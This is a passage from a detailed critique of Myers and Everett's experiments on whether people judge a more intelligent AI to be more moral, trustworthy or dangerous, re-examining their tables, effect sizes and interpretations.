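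- Pilot D: 0.44 / 2.25 ≈ 0.20
- Study 1b: 1.11 / 3.42 ≈ 0.32

These figures are much closer together than the rises themselves. They are rough, because a point near the bottom of a rating scale may not mean the same as a point near the top, and because different people took part in each study. Still, they suggest that people expect a similar gain in morality for each point of intelligence an AI gains, whether it starts out clever or stupid. If so, the effect in Pilot C was small mainly because there was less intelligence left to gain.

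None of the two-group studies included an ordinary AI for comparison, so they cannot show whether high intelligence raised morality ratings or low intelligence reduced them. The closest comparison is the AI in Pilot C before its upgrade, which had a morality rating of 3.22. The four AIs with low intelligence in Pilots A and B and Studies 1a and 1b scored between 2.43 and 2.72, at least half a point lower. Their highly intelligent counterparts scored between 3.20 and 3.65, so the highest was less than half a point above the Pilot C rating and one was no higher. Comparing across studies is risky, particularly since the later ones asked about morality in different words, but people may well mark an unintelligent AI down more than they mark a highly intelligent one up.

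People could reasonably doubt that a chatbot that makes up nonexistent proteins can tell right from wrong. Expecting a system that already answers most questions well to become kinder as it answers more of them requires a further assumption. A study with three groups, including one that reads about an AI of average ability, could separately measure how much low ability lowers people's moral expectations and how much high ability raises them.

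Both readings suggest that further progress by systems people already consider capable would do little to improve their moral reputation, though this is an interpretation that Myers and Everett did not test. In Pilot C, an upgrade that took OmegaAI from about the level of ChatGPT almost to superintelligence raised its morality rating by a quarter of a point. A routine announcement that a new model beats the previous one on some tests would presumably have a smaller effect. The larger shifts would come when people who had thought chatbots only repeated text became convinced that they could reason.

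This conclusion needs care for two reasons. Each participant read about a single jump, so we don't know whether several small gains, announced one after another, would add up to a large one. Also, the AI in Pilot C was comparable to whatever participants understood current models to be. That standard rises as models improve, so someone who now uses a much better chatbot might start from a different rating and react differently to an upgrade.

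### How well the designs isolate intelligence

The successful AI in Pilot B's vaccine story is useful as well as clever. It may save lives, and it confirms that its developers were telling the truth, while the unsuccessful one wastes the experts' time with invented proteins. People might well rate the first as more moral for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the story may confound intelligence with beneficial outcomes, and say that they used more general descriptions in the later studies for this reason. In Pilot B, morality ratings rose by 0.51 points for each point of perceived intelligence, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 in the other five studies. The vaccine cannot be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared in those five, but Pilot B probably exaggerates how strongly people infer morality from intelligence.

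Pilot A has a similar problem, although Myers and Everett do not discuss it. According to the pessimistic text, chatbots do not understand anything. A reader who accepts this has a direct reason to think that AI will not understand ethics, without inferring it from a lack of intelligence. The two texts also differ in tone, since one describes an unprecedented breakthrough and the other an illusion.

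The before-and-after studies have a different weakness, in that no group read about an irrelevant change. If some participants had read that a breakthrough let OmegaAI run on half the electricity, and their morality ratings had also risen by 0.24, Pilot C would provide no evidence about the effect of intelligence. People might raise their second rating because reading about a remarkable improvement leads them to assume the AI is better all round, or because being asked the same question twice suggests that the answer should have changed.

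Myers and Everett partly answer the objection that the inference is merely a product of repeated questions. They point out that ratings did not all move together, as they would if people were simply giving higher marks to anything that had improved. In Pilot C, participants trusted the more intelligent AI slightly less than before, even though they rated it as slightly more moral. The effect also appeared in the studies that compared separate groups, where nobody rated the same AI twice. Together, these points make the objection unlikely to be right, but they do not show how much of the rise in any one study would have happened anyway. This uncertainty matters most for Pilot C, where the whole effect is a quarter of a point, and least for Study 1b, where it is more than four times as large.

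The wording of Study 1a may also have encouraged people to infer morality from intelligence. After reading about the experts' tests, participants had to say what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence. Those who had never thought of intelligence as a guide to morality might have concluded that they were supposed to use it as one. They had little other information, because the vignette did not mention who had built OmegaAI, what it was for or how it had behaved.

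Vignettes are good at showing whether a piece of information can affect a judgment, because they remove everything else that might affect it. For the same reason, they tend to overstate how much the information matters in ordinary life. Someone judging a real chatbot may know that it gave a friend bad advice, or that a newspaper accused its developer of stealing data, and could easily give these facts more weight than a claim about its intelligence. Myers and Everett accept that their descriptions simplify real systems. They suggest letting participants watch an AI perform a task, give advice or make moral decisions, to test whether seeing its intelligence has the same effect as reading about it.

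They also propose varying intelligence and morality in the same experiment. In the existing studies, participants learned about one trait and guessed the other. Participants who instead read about an AI that was highly intelligent but extremely low in morality might ignore its intelligence when rating its morality, or even rate it as less moral because of its intelligence. The result would show whether people infer morality from intelligence only when they have no better evidence.

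Another concern is that each study measured morality with single questions. One question can't show whether people are answering consistently, and an unusual reading of the word "moral" affects the whole result. The comparison with a human provides a second measurement, which rose in every study. Myers and Everett used three questions for each aspect of morality in their last three studies and still found increases.

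The participants all lived in the United Kingdom and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age in each study was between 41 and 45, and about 60% of participants in Pilots A, C and D were men. Each study excluded the 6% to 18% of recruits who failed the attention checks, so the results describe people who read the texts with some care. Myers and Everett acknowledge that attitudes to morality, intelligence and technology vary between cultures, and they call for studies in other countries.

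The records are inconsistent about whether Study 1a was preregistered. The article describes all nine studies as preregistered, and the supplementary materials link to a preregistration for Study 1a, but a list of deviations at the end of those materials identifies Study 1a as the only exception. The inconsistency matters little because the result of Study 1a closely resembles that of Study 1b.

### Whether people who know more about AI answer differently

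Myers and Everett found no evidence that people who think they know more about AI are less likely to infer morality from intelligence. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they knew about AI and its uses. In Pilot A, people who claimed to know more expected AI to be more intelligent but not significantly more moral, and the optimistic forecast affected their ratings of its morality about as much as it affected everyone else's. Familiarity also made no detectable difference to morality ratings in Pilots B and D or in Study 1a.

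The exception was Pilot C, where the more familiar people said they were with AI, the less their morality ratings rose after the upgrade. This was true whether they had read that the AI had become more intelligent or more moral, so it looks more like a general reluctance to be impressed than a specific doubt about intelligence. It was also one of many exploratory tests, and some of those would be expected to give a positive result by chance.

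People often misjudge their own knowledge, so from Study 1b onwards Myers and Everett added a short quiz from the Pew Research Center. One question asked which of several kinds of customer service uses AI (the answer was a chatbot that replies immediately). Quiz scores made no difference to morality ratings in Study 1b. But the questions were easy, and most participants in a later study got all of them right. Such a quiz can identify people who have barely heard of AI, but it can't distinguish an interested newspaper reader from an engineer who trains language models. Real expertise may still weaken the inference from intelligence to morality.

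### Similar findings elsewhere

Myers and Everett published their article in June 2026, and no independent team seems to have repeated their experiments yet. The nearest parallel from outside Britain is a survey of 758 people in Malaysia, reported by Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Nearly all respondents were between 18 and 23, and about three-quarters used chatbots at least a few times a week. They read examples of personal dilemmas, such as a conflict between religious beliefs and a private choice, and imagined asking a chatbot like ChatGPT for advice. They then rated chatbots on several qualities.

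Respondents who thought chatbots were more intelligent also thought they were more moral. The association was small. An intelligence rating one standard deviation higher predicted a morality rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, after controlling for the other perceptions in the analysis, including how likeable, lifelike and humanlike chatbots seemed. Those controls make it less likely that the association comes only from people who like chatbots and rate them highly on everything.

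This result fits the British experiments but can't confirm them. Liew and colleagues did not vary how intelligent the chatbots were, so respondents may have judged the chatbots intelligent because their moral advice seemed good. The survey also defined morality mostly as an ability to tell right from wrong and make moral judgments, which is closer to moral competence than to goodness. Respondents who thought chatbots were more intelligent were not significantly more likely to see them as acting independently, a finding relevant to Pilot D. It suggests that people do not treat intelligence and autonomy as the same thing, at least in chatbots, which is another reason to vary them separately in experiments.

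Ladak and colleagues found a related pattern among American adults, who ascribed more moral agency to entities they thought had more mental agency, which covers abilities such as thinking and planning. This evidence is also correlational. It doesn't show that people expected the more capable machines to behave well, because someone can have a lot of moral agency and still behave badly.

Most experiments involving an AI's competence have asked people to judge a decision rather than a character. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), found that people approved less of withdrawing a patient's life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human did, partly because they saw the AI as less competent. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* found that people objected more when a robot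 nurse forced medication on a patient than when a human nurse did, regardless of how competent the robot seemed. Greater perceived competence may therefore make some decisions by machines more acceptable but not others. Neither result shows whether people think a competent machine is a morally better one, the question Myers and Everett set out to answer.

The results for AI are hardest to reconcile with research on enhanced humans. Myers and Everett report that Koverola and colleagues found in 2022 that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a person had acquired it through brain technology. Myers and Everett suggest that changing a human brain may strike people as impure or unnatural, while a machine that was artificial from the beginning does not. This could explain why the results for AI are different, but it does not easily explain Study 1b, in which participants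 rated Tom as slightly more moral after he took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent.

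## Whether people expect better understanding or better motives, and why

In the six studies that asked how moral an AI was, participants who rated the more intelligent AI as more moral may have meant only that it would know more about morality. That view is easier to defend than the belief that it would also care more about acting well.

Myers and Everett use a dog to illustrate the difference between moral understanding and moral motivation. A person may know that a hard kick would hurt the dog, that it does not want to be kicked and that most people would condemn kicking it, yet have no wish to spare it pain. Myers and Everett suggest that highly intelligent psychopaths can predict and report other people's moral judgments without any moral commitment of their own. Such knowledge can even make a badly motivated agent more harmful. For example, a program built to trick pensioners out of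 their savings would succeed more often if it knew exactly what they regard as honest behaviour.

The inference from intelligence to morality is therefore more worrying when people expect better motives, because they may then see no need to ask what the AI will do with its understanding. People who expect only better understanding still have good reason to ask.

### Studies that separate understanding from caring

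In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, Myers and Everett asked about understanding and motives separately. Three questions measured moral competence:

- how much the agent knows about people's moral norms, and understands when and why they call things wrong
- how well it can predict when its actions might have morally good or bad outcomes
- how well it can explain or justify why an action was right or wrong

Three more measured moral motivation:

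- how concerned it is with avoiding harm
- how motivated it is to help others
- how fair it is, meaning how much it is motivated by concerns about equality, discrimination and being impartial

They averaged the answers to each set of three, which gave every agent one score for competence and one for motivation.

They also narrowed intelligence to the ability to achieve "whatever goal" the agent was working towards, and that ability gives no direct reason to expect better motives.

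Study 2a compared separate groups, as Study 1a had, and Study 2b used the before-and-after design of Study 1b. In Study 2a, 166 of the 353 participants read about OmegaAI and the others about Tom. In Study 2b, 170 of the 362 participants read about OmegaAI. The results for the AI were:

| Study | Quality | Less intelligent AI, 1 to 7 | More intelligent AI, 1 to 7 | *d* | More intelligent AI compared with an average person, −3 to +3 |
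|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Moral competence | 2.08 | 4.01 | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| 2a | Moral motivation | 2.77 | 4.03 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 2b | Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 1.52 | 0.41 |
| 2b | Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

Participants expected a more intelligent AI both to understand more and to care more. The difference in motivation was 65% as large as the difference in competence in Study 2a and 70% as large in Study 2b. So the belief that a more intelligent AI would know the rules better probably does not fully explain the results of the earlier studies.

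The highly intelligent AI also matched the average person in Study 2a and came out slightly ahead in Study 2b, whereas the more intelligent AI had fallen clearly short in all six earlier studies. The new questions are a more likely reason for the change than the new definition of intelligence, which can hardly explain it because it gives people less reason to expect moral improvement. Someone may hesitate to call a machine "moral" and still agree that it is fair or that it tries to avoid harm. If so, the earlier finding that even a very intelligent AI seems morally worse than a person depends partly on how researchers ask.

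In Study 2a, participants rated the highly intelligent AI far above the average person in intelligence, at 2.14 on a scale with a maximum of 3, but no higher than the average person in moral competence. Dung, by contrast, thinks a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human. If he and other defenders of the orthogonality thesis are right, people may underestimate a superintelligent AI's moral knowledge and overestimate how good its motives would be.

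Participants may not have followed the narrow definition closely. Myers and Everett added it to the earlier descriptions, in which the breakthrough improved the agent's ability to acquire knowledge and solve problems. An agent that acquires knowledge faster could also learn moral norms faster, so the earlier descriptions may explain some of the rise in competence. They give no similar reason for the agent to become kinder.

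Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference to the motivation ratings, whether Myers and Everett measured that knowledge by people's own estimates or by the short quiz.

### Asking people directly what would change

People can repeatedly make an inference without agreeing with the principle behind it. In Stellar and Willer's *Unethical and Inept?* (2018), participants judged wrongdoers less competent even though they regarded morality and competence as independent. Participants who gave a more intelligent AI a higher moral rating might likewise have denied, if asked, that intelligence improves character.

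In Study 3, Myers and Everett told 365 participants that either OmegaAI or Tom had gone from very low intelligence to superintelligence, then asked how this had affected the agent's qualities. Participants answered on sliders from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased), with 0 for no change. The 187 people who read about OmegaAI gave average answers of 43.09 for intelligence, 19.45 for moral competence and 14.19 for moral motivation.

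These participants openly said they expected better motives, though they expected motives to change much less than intelligence. The effect size for motivation was 0.92, which is large by convention, but the average answer was fairly cautious, at 14 on a slider that goes up to 50. Participants also disagreed with each other, with a standard deviation of 15.45. If the answers followed a bell curve, nearly one person in five expected no improvement or a decline.

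Study 3 shows that people expect a breakthrough in machine learning to improve an AI's motives, but it doesn't show that they think greater intelligence causes the improvement. Participants used sliders to rate what had changed "as a result of this new breakthrough", which could include changes not caused by the AI's greater intelligence. Myers and Everett conclude that participants cannot merely have expected morality to improve at the same time as intelligence, but a participant could easily think that a great advance in machine learning would also help developers train an AI to treat people well.

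### Whether people judge a human in the same way

Tom's intelligence changed as OmegaAI's did, except that he took a pill to become more intelligent in the before-and-after studies and in Study 3. Myers and Everett found that participants also gave Tom higher moral ratings when he was more intelligent, so people don't make this inference only about machines. The next table shows how much higher the more intelligent agent scored than the less intelligent one. The Study 3 figures are the changes participants expected, measured on the slider.

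| Study | Quality | AI's gain | Tom's gain | Statistically significant difference between the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Morality | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| 1b | Morality | 1.11 | 0.23 | Yes, larger for the AI |
| 2a | Moral competence | 1.93 | 2.59 | Yes, larger for Tom |
| 2a | Moral motivation | 1.26 | 0.86 | No |
| 2b | Moral competence | 2.51 | 2.41 | No |
| 2b | Moral motivation | 1.75 | 0.84 | Yes, larger for the AI |
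| 3 | Moral competence | 19.45 | 19.19 | No |
| 3 | Moral motivation | 14.19 | 11.81 | No |

Myers and Everett overgeneralize when they write that their participants linked intelligence with morality more strongly in AI than in humans. The AI gained significantly more than Tom, the human, on only two of the eight measures, and Tom gained significantly more on one. In Study 1a, when participants compared each agent with an average person, the gains were almost identical, at 0.75 for the AI and 0.72 for Tom.

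Study 3 does not settle the question either. For moral competence, the Bayes factor of 0.12 is good evidence that people expected the same change in both agents. For motivation, it was 0.38, which is too close to 1 by the researchers' own standard to support either answer, so people might still expect a slightly bigger improvement in an AI's motives than in a man's.

In both cases where the AI gained more than Tom, participants rated the same agent twice. They first rated Tom near the average person and the AI far below, so the AI had further to rise. This only partly explains its larger gain, because the AI's average rating also covered more of the distance from its starting point to the top of the scale. In Study 1b it covered 24% of that distance, compared with 8% for Tom. For motivation in Study 2b, it covered 41%, compared with 27% for Tom.

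People may also be less sure how moral an AI is, and so more easily swayed by new information. Most of us have a settled idea of how moral an ordinary man is likely to be, and learning that he has become more intelligent does little to change it. The first ratings in Study 1b fit this account, since participants disagreed more about the AI's morality (a standard deviation of 1.34) than about Tom's (1.05). This difference in certainty could also explain why the gap shrank in Study 3. A participant might choose "somewhat increased" for both agents while imagining a larger increase for OmegaAI than for Tom.

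The difference between man and machine is clearer when competence is compared with motivation. In Studies 2a and 2b, Tom's gain in motivation was about a third of his gain in competence, while the AI's was about two-thirds. Participants in Study 2a thought a highly intelligent Tom understood morality much better than he cared about it (5.64 and 4.65), but gave the highly intelligent AI nearly the same score for both (4.01 and 4.03). They apparently found it easier to imagine a clever man who knows what is right but doesn't much care than to imagine such a machine. In discussing trust, Myers and Everett suggest that it is less natural to think of an AI as deliberately cruel. The difference between man and machine was much smaller in Study 3, so it may depend on the kind of question. If it is real, people are less alert to a gap between knowing and caring in an AI, which is the case that philosophers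 such as Bostrom worry about most.

One result in the supplementary materials seems to contradict all this, but it could come from the way two groups were combined. Before the upgrades in Study 1b, participants who thought Tom was more intelligent tended to think he was less moral (a correlation of −0.24), and Myers and Everett take this to mean that people expect more intelligent humans to be less moral. They had combined participants who read that Tom was very unintelligent with others who read that he was very immoral. The first group gave him a low score for intelligence and an ordinary one for morality, and the second group did the reverse. Combining these scores would produce a negative correlation even if nobody saw any connection between the two traits.

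### Whether a halo effect is enough

Myers and Everett argue that a halo effect, in which one good impression improves all the others, cannot be the whole explanation, partly because information about morality had a bigger effect on perceived intelligence than the other way round. In Pilots C and D and Studies 1a and 1b, some participants read about an agent's morality instead of its intelligence, so we can compare the inference in both directions:

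| Study and agent | Gain in morality when the text was about intelligence | Gain in intelligence when the text was about morality |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot C, AI | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Pilot D, AI | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Study 1a, AI | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Study 1b, AI | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Study 1a, Tom | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Study 1b, Tom | 0.23 | 0.55 |

On these figures, information about morality had the bigger effect for Tom in both studies, but for the AI only in Pilot D. However, when participants in Pilot C compared the AI with a human, its intelligence gained more than its morality had (0.64 and 0.23). The difference Myers and Everett report for Study 1b appeared only for Tom. The AI's two gains in that study were about equal, with a slight difference in the opposite direction.

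Even a consistent difference would not rule out a halo effect. Lee (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read pairs of statements about a person's morality, sociability or competence, matched for how good or bad they were. The statements about morality changed participants' overall impression the most. If a halo effect works through the overall impression, positive information about morality should raise ratings of intelligence more than positive information about intelligence raises ratings of morality.

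Myers and Everett also point out that the effects differed between Tom and the AI, and that intelligence improved perceived competence more than perceived motivation. Neither fact rules out a halo effect. A good impression could affect judgments of an AI more because people are less sure about it to begin with. Moral competence overlaps with intelligence, so people would expect it to rise even without a halo effect, and a halo effect could still account for all of the smaller rise in perceived motivation.

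The two pilots provide better evidence. In Pilot C, where the moral upgrade made OmegaAI more caring, its morality rating rose by 1.90 points and its intelligence rating by only 0.12, which could easily be chance. The intelligence rating had room to rise further, because it rose by 0.95 among participants who read about greater intelligence. In Pilot D, where the text described better moral *understanding*, the morality rating rose by a similar amount, but the intelligence rating rose by 1.58.

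The comparison is imperfect because the AI in Pilot D started from a much lower intelligence rating. Participants in that pilot also read that the system had often been worse than ChatGPT at answering basic questions, which may have led them to assume that it no longer was. A halo effect probably contributes to the results, particularly for motivation, but it doesn't fully explain them, because participants seem to have paid attention to what kind of moral improvement they were reading about.

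### Projection, developers and machines that have to work it out

Participants may believe that intelligence and morality go together in people and apply the same belief to machines. Myers and Everett think this explanation is hard to reconcile with a stronger effect for AI than for humans. It remains plausible, though, because the effect was stronger in only some of the comparisons, and people's uncertainty about AI might explain those. Myers and Everett suggest asking the same questions about animals or imaginary aliens. If people also expected the more intelligent ones to be more moral, they would seem to believe that intelligence and morality go together in minds generally.

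A different form of projection would explain why the AI sometimes gained more than Tom. People might see a very unintelligent AI as a tool without motives, and a more intelligent one as something like a person. They would credit the more intelligent AI with the ordinary concern for others that they expect of most people. Tom was already a person, so his motivation rating had less room to rise. This would fit Studies 2a and 2b, in which the intelligent AI's motivation reached roughly the average person's level. It fits Studies 1a and 1b less well, since the AI stayed well below that level in both.

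Another possibility is that people trust developers to improve an AI's values along with its abilities. Myers and Everett reply that Tom has no developers, and that their text attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone. Because Tom has no developers, trust in them can't explain every result, but it could still explain why the AI gained 0.88 points more than Tom in Study 1b. The second point holds only if participants added nothing to what they read, which is doubtful when the description was a few sentences long. Study 3 is stronger evidence against this explanation. If people were counting on developers, they should have expected a clearly bigger improvement in OmegaAI's motives than in Tom's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

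Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural and intuitive in humans, who therefore don't need to be especially clever to be good. On this view, a machine has no such intuitions and would have to work out right and wrong by reasoning, so its morality would depend more on its intelligence. This explanation predicts that greater intelligence would improve an AI's moral competence more than Tom's, but the gains in competence were about the same in Studies 2b and 3, and Tom's was larger in Study 2a. The AI did gain more than Tom in Study 2b, but in motivation.

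The suggestion can still hold if people also believe that a machine could reason its way into caring, which would be a folk version of internalism about moral motivation. Nobody asked participants whether they believed this. The other half of the suggestion fits poorly with their judgments of an immoral Tom. In Study 1a, participants rated him less intelligent than an equally immoral AI (3.81 compared with 4.69) and slightly less intelligent than the average person. If they thought that a human needs no special intelligence to be good, it is odd that learning he was immoral made him seem less intelligent.

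### What people mean by a fair machine

The ratings of motivation may not be entirely about motives. The question about fairness mentioned being "unbiased and impartial", and a program that marks every exam by the same rules is impartial without caring about the students. Avoiding harm may not require better motives either, since a medical program can injure fewer patients just by being more accurate. A participant who expected a more intelligent AI to make fewer mistakes might therefore have given it a higher score for motivation.

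Myers and Everett report only the average of the three motivation questions, so we can't see which answers changed. Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. In Study 2b the AI's average rose by 1.75 points, which means that the three answers together rose by

3 × 1.75 = 5.25 points.

The fairness question alone could hardly account for this, because the scale is 6 points long. If fairness and harm avoidance rose in Study 2b but the desire to help did not, each would have had to rise by about 2.6 points, more than the 2.51-point rise in moral competence, which measures knowledge and prediction directly. It would be strange if expected accuracy affected those two answers more than it affected competence, so participants very probably expected a greater desire to help as well. In Study 2a, the two answers would have had to rise by 1.89 points each, about as much as competence did, so expected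 accuracy alone could still explain that result.

Even participants who expected a greater desire to help may not have expected better motives. Companies build assistants to be helpful, so a participant might call a better assistant more motivated to help, as loosely as a driver says the car "wants" to pull to the left. The descriptions also never said what OmegaAI's goal was. Participants who assumed the goal was useful could expect OmegaAI to be more helpful once it was better at achieving that goal, without expecting the goal to change.

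Myers and Everett argue that people who attribute motives to an AI may be assuming more than its training provides. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer. They argue that this makes the system behave as if it cares about human welfare, without giving it an intrinsic concern for it. But their questions did not separate participants who expected intrinsic concern from those who expected only considerate behaviour. Expecting considerate behaviour could also be a mistake, since greater skill at achieving goals does not guarantee it.

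A better test would tell participants the AI's goal. For example, they could read about an AI whose only aim is to sell as many high-interest loans as possible, and which then becomes far more intelligent. If they still thought it had become fairer and more concerned with avoiding harm, they would be expecting intelligence to change its goal, because neither greater accuracy nor an assumed good purpose could easily explain their answer.

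### People who become superhumanly intelligent

Research on enhanced humans appears to point the other way, but Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022), in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, summarise their results a little differently from Myers and Everett. In six experiments, participants read about people with brain implants that affected memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. The researchers measured whether participants approved of the implants, thought them fair, and saw the people who had them as less than fully human. Participants generally approved of implants that cured ailments or even raised people to the best human performance, but were more opposed to those that gave superhuman abilities.

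People can oppose an implant without expecting it to make its owner a worse person, just as a cycling fan may condemn doping without thinking that the drug makes a rider unkind. Seeing someone as less human comes closer to a judgment about character, but superhuman intelligence could make an enhanced person seem less like other people, while greater intelligence could make an AI seem more like them.

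The objections to enhancement also fit an AI poorly, because an AI that becomes more intelligent is not cheating a rival or departing from human nature. Koverola and colleagues found that people who condemned implants tended to be more easily disgusted by sexual matters and to care more about moral values that bind groups together, such as loyalty and purity. This is consistent with Myers and Everett's suggestion that people find it unnatural to alter a human brain. Participants in *How pills undermine skills* (2021) objected to taking drugs that improve thinking for use in competitions because they considered it unfair, even when the drugs were legal, affordable and available to everyone. Those who objected gave less of the credit for winning to the winner's skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* also lists concerns about fairness, authenticity and human nature.

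Tom, however, is human, and participants in each of the three studies that gave him a pill did not, on average, think it made him less moral. If people believed that artificially acquired intelligence damages character, Tom should have gained less from the pill than from being intelligent without it. Answers to the general question about morality fit that prediction, since he gained 0.60 in Study 1a, where there was no pill, and 0.23 in Study 1b. Answers to the questions about motivation do not, since he gained almost the same amount in Studies 2a and 2b (0.86 and 0.84).

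Part of the explanation may be that Tom started with very low intelligence. The pill first raised him to an ordinary level, as a treatment would, and then took him far beyond it. Koverola and colleagues found that people approve of the first kind of change and are warier of the second, so approval of the treatment could have hidden any unease about the boost. A study in which Tom starts with average intelligence would separate the two. Researchers could ask participants both whether it was wrong of him to take the pill and whether it made him a better or worse person, since someone might well think taking it was wrong and still expect his character to stay the same.

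## How a gain in intelligence changes trust and perceived danger

People who read that an AI has become more intelligent sometimes rate it as both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In Myers and Everett's Pilot D, OmegaAI became an autonomous general intelligence. Its average trust rating rose from 2.96 to 3.37 on a seven-point scale, and its average danger rating from 3.92 to 4.81.

These answers contradict each other only if danger is simply the opposite of trust. A skilled locksmith is easier to trust with a jammed front door than a clumsy one, but would also make a more dangerous burglar. Some questionnaires still treat trust and danger as opposites. Myers and Everett give the example of the Trust in Automation Scale, which combines statements such as "I can trust the system" with reverse-scored statements about harmful outcomes. If they had averaged Pilot D's trust ratings with reversed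 danger ratings, the overall change would have been

(0.41 − 0.89) / 2 = −0.24.

That would have looked like a small loss of trust, even though participants said that OmegaAI had become more trustworthy.

The averages don't show that the same people gave both answers. Some participants may have become more trusting while others became more afraid. To find out, researchers would need to compare each participant's change in trust with their change in perceived danger.

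### Results for the AI in all nine studies

The first number in each pair below is the rating for the less intelligent AI, or before the upgrade. A positive *d* means the rating was higher for the more intelligent AI. The Study 3 figures are the average changes participants expected, in slider points. In the last column, "Unclear" marks a Bayes factor between one-third and 3.

| Study | Trust, 1 to 7 | *d* | Danger, 1 to 7 | *d* | Did danger change? |
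|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 3.26, 3.80 | 0.40 | 4.05, 5.08 | 0.70 | Rose |
| Pilot B | 3.10, 4.63 | 1.13 | 4.39, 4.07 | −0.22 | Unclear |
| Pilot C | 3.82, 3.64 | −0.16 | 4.06, 4.89 | 0.80 | Rose |
| Pilot D | 2.96, 3.37 | 0.37 | 3.92, 4.81 | 0.68 | Rose |
| Study 1a | 2.70, 4.29 | 1.16 | 4.38, 4.39 | 0.00 | No |
| Study 1b | 2.49, 4.29 | 1.02 | 4.49, 4.51 | 0.01 | No |
| Study 2a | 2.51, 4.48 | 1.32 | 4.60, 4.49 | −0.08 | No |
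| Study 2b | 2.48, 4.52 | 1.05 | 4.68, 4.31 | −0.17 | Unclear |
| Study 3 | +18.05 (slider) | 0.78 | +12.80 (slider) | 0.46 | Rose |

Trust and perceived danger both clearly rose only in Pilots A and D and Study 3. In Pilot C, danger rose but trust did not. In the other five studies, trust rose a lot and danger stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Trust rose most, by 1.5 to 2 points, in the five studies where participants compared a highly intelligent AI with one that was very unintelligent or had failed its test. Much of the rise may reflect distrust of an incompetent AI, since few people would trust one that invents proteins when asked for a vaccine. In Pilot C, where OmegaAI was already comparable to ChatGPT, making it far more intelligent did not increase trust.

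Incompetence may also explain why danger ratings often stayed flat. Participants in those five studies rated the unintelligent AIs between 4.38 and 4.68 for danger, higher than the 4.06 that Pilot C participants gave the ordinary chatbot at the start. People may fear a stupid AI because it makes mistakes and a brilliant one because it is powerful. If so, danger ratings could have stayed the same in Study 1b because one fear replaced the other, not because people thought intelligence was unrelated to danger. This reading is tentative because it compares different groups of participants, and nobody asked them what kind of danger they had in mind.

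The way researchers ask the question also seems to matter. Studies 2b and 3 described much the same upgrade, from very low intelligence to superintelligence. In Study 2b, participants rated OmegaAI before and after the upgrade, and on average they thought it had become slightly less dangerous, if anything. In Study 3, participants were asked directly how the upgrade had changed the danger, and on average they expected an increase. Participants in Study 2b had just rated an incompetent AI and may still have been thinking about its mistakes, while those in Study 3 may have thought only about what greater intelligence would add. Answers about danger in Study 3 also varied widely (SD = 27.69). If they followed a bell curve, about a third of participants expected OmegaAI to become no more dangerous or even safer.

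### Where the article's summary differs from its tables

Myers and Everett write in their general discussion that higher intelligence increased perceived trustworthiness in all their studies. But trust did not rise in Pilot C, and the Bayes factor of 0.88 leaves open whether it fell. This exception matters because Pilot C began with the AI most like the chatbots people already use.

Their summary of how dangerous people thought Tom was is also wrong. They report that higher intelligence reduced perceived danger from humans in Study 1a, and later write that intelligence reduced fear only of humans, not of AI. But Tom's danger rating in Study 1a was 3.18 when he had low intelligence and 3.40 when he had high intelligence, a difference that is not statistically significant. His other results were:

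- Study 1b: 3.34 before the pill and 3.98 after it
- Study 2a: 3.65 with low intelligence and 4.10 with high intelligence
- Study 2b: 3.33 before the pill and 3.87 after it
- Study 3: an expected increase of 4.23 points on the slider

Greater intelligence never made Tom seem less dangerous. The evidence that it made him seem more dangerous is strong in Studies 1b and 2b and weaker in Studies 2a and 3. Perceived danger fell by a statistically significant amount only for the AI, in Pilot B and Study 2b, and the Bayes factors for both drops were inconclusive.

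The results for Pilot B contain a smaller error. The supplementary materials give a *t* statistic of 3.60 for the difference in perceived danger, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 2.1. The reported *p* value and effect size match the lower figure, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

High trust also need not mean low perceived danger. After the upgrades in Study 2b, participants trusted OmegaAI and Tom about equally (4.52 and 4.48) but rated OmegaAI as more dangerous (4.31 and 3.87).

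### The power to harm and the will to harm

Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence affects perceived danger in two opposite ways. Their explanation works roughly as follows:

1. People read that an AI has become more intelligent and conclude that it can do more.
2. An AI that can do more could also do more damage, so it seems more dangerous.
3. People also infer that its motives have improved, so it seems less likely to want to cause harm, and therefore less dangerous.
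4. Greater ability and better motives are both reasons to trust it.

On this view, trust should usually rise, while perceived danger could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether the second or third step has the larger effect. Myers and Everett worry that the third step reduces the alarm people would otherwise feel about a very capable AI, and so leads them to underestimate the risk.

The results across studies fit this explanation well. In Pilots A, C and D, where perceived danger rose, the more intelligent AI was rated only 0.24 to 0.63 points more moral. In the five other studies that used the seven-point scale, the gain in morality or moral motivation was 0.93 to 1.75 points, and perceived danger did not rise. But those five were also the studies in which the less intelligent AI was incompetent. The danger ratings might therefore have stayed flat because people stopped worrying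 about the AI's mistakes, rather than because they thought it had become kinder.

Pilot C's trust ratings fit the explanation less well. Participants thought OmegaAI had become more intelligent and slightly more moral, which should have given them two reasons to trust it more. Perhaps the prospect of a superintelligent AI frightened them enough to reduce their trust. The explanation would then also need to include an effect of perceived danger on trust.

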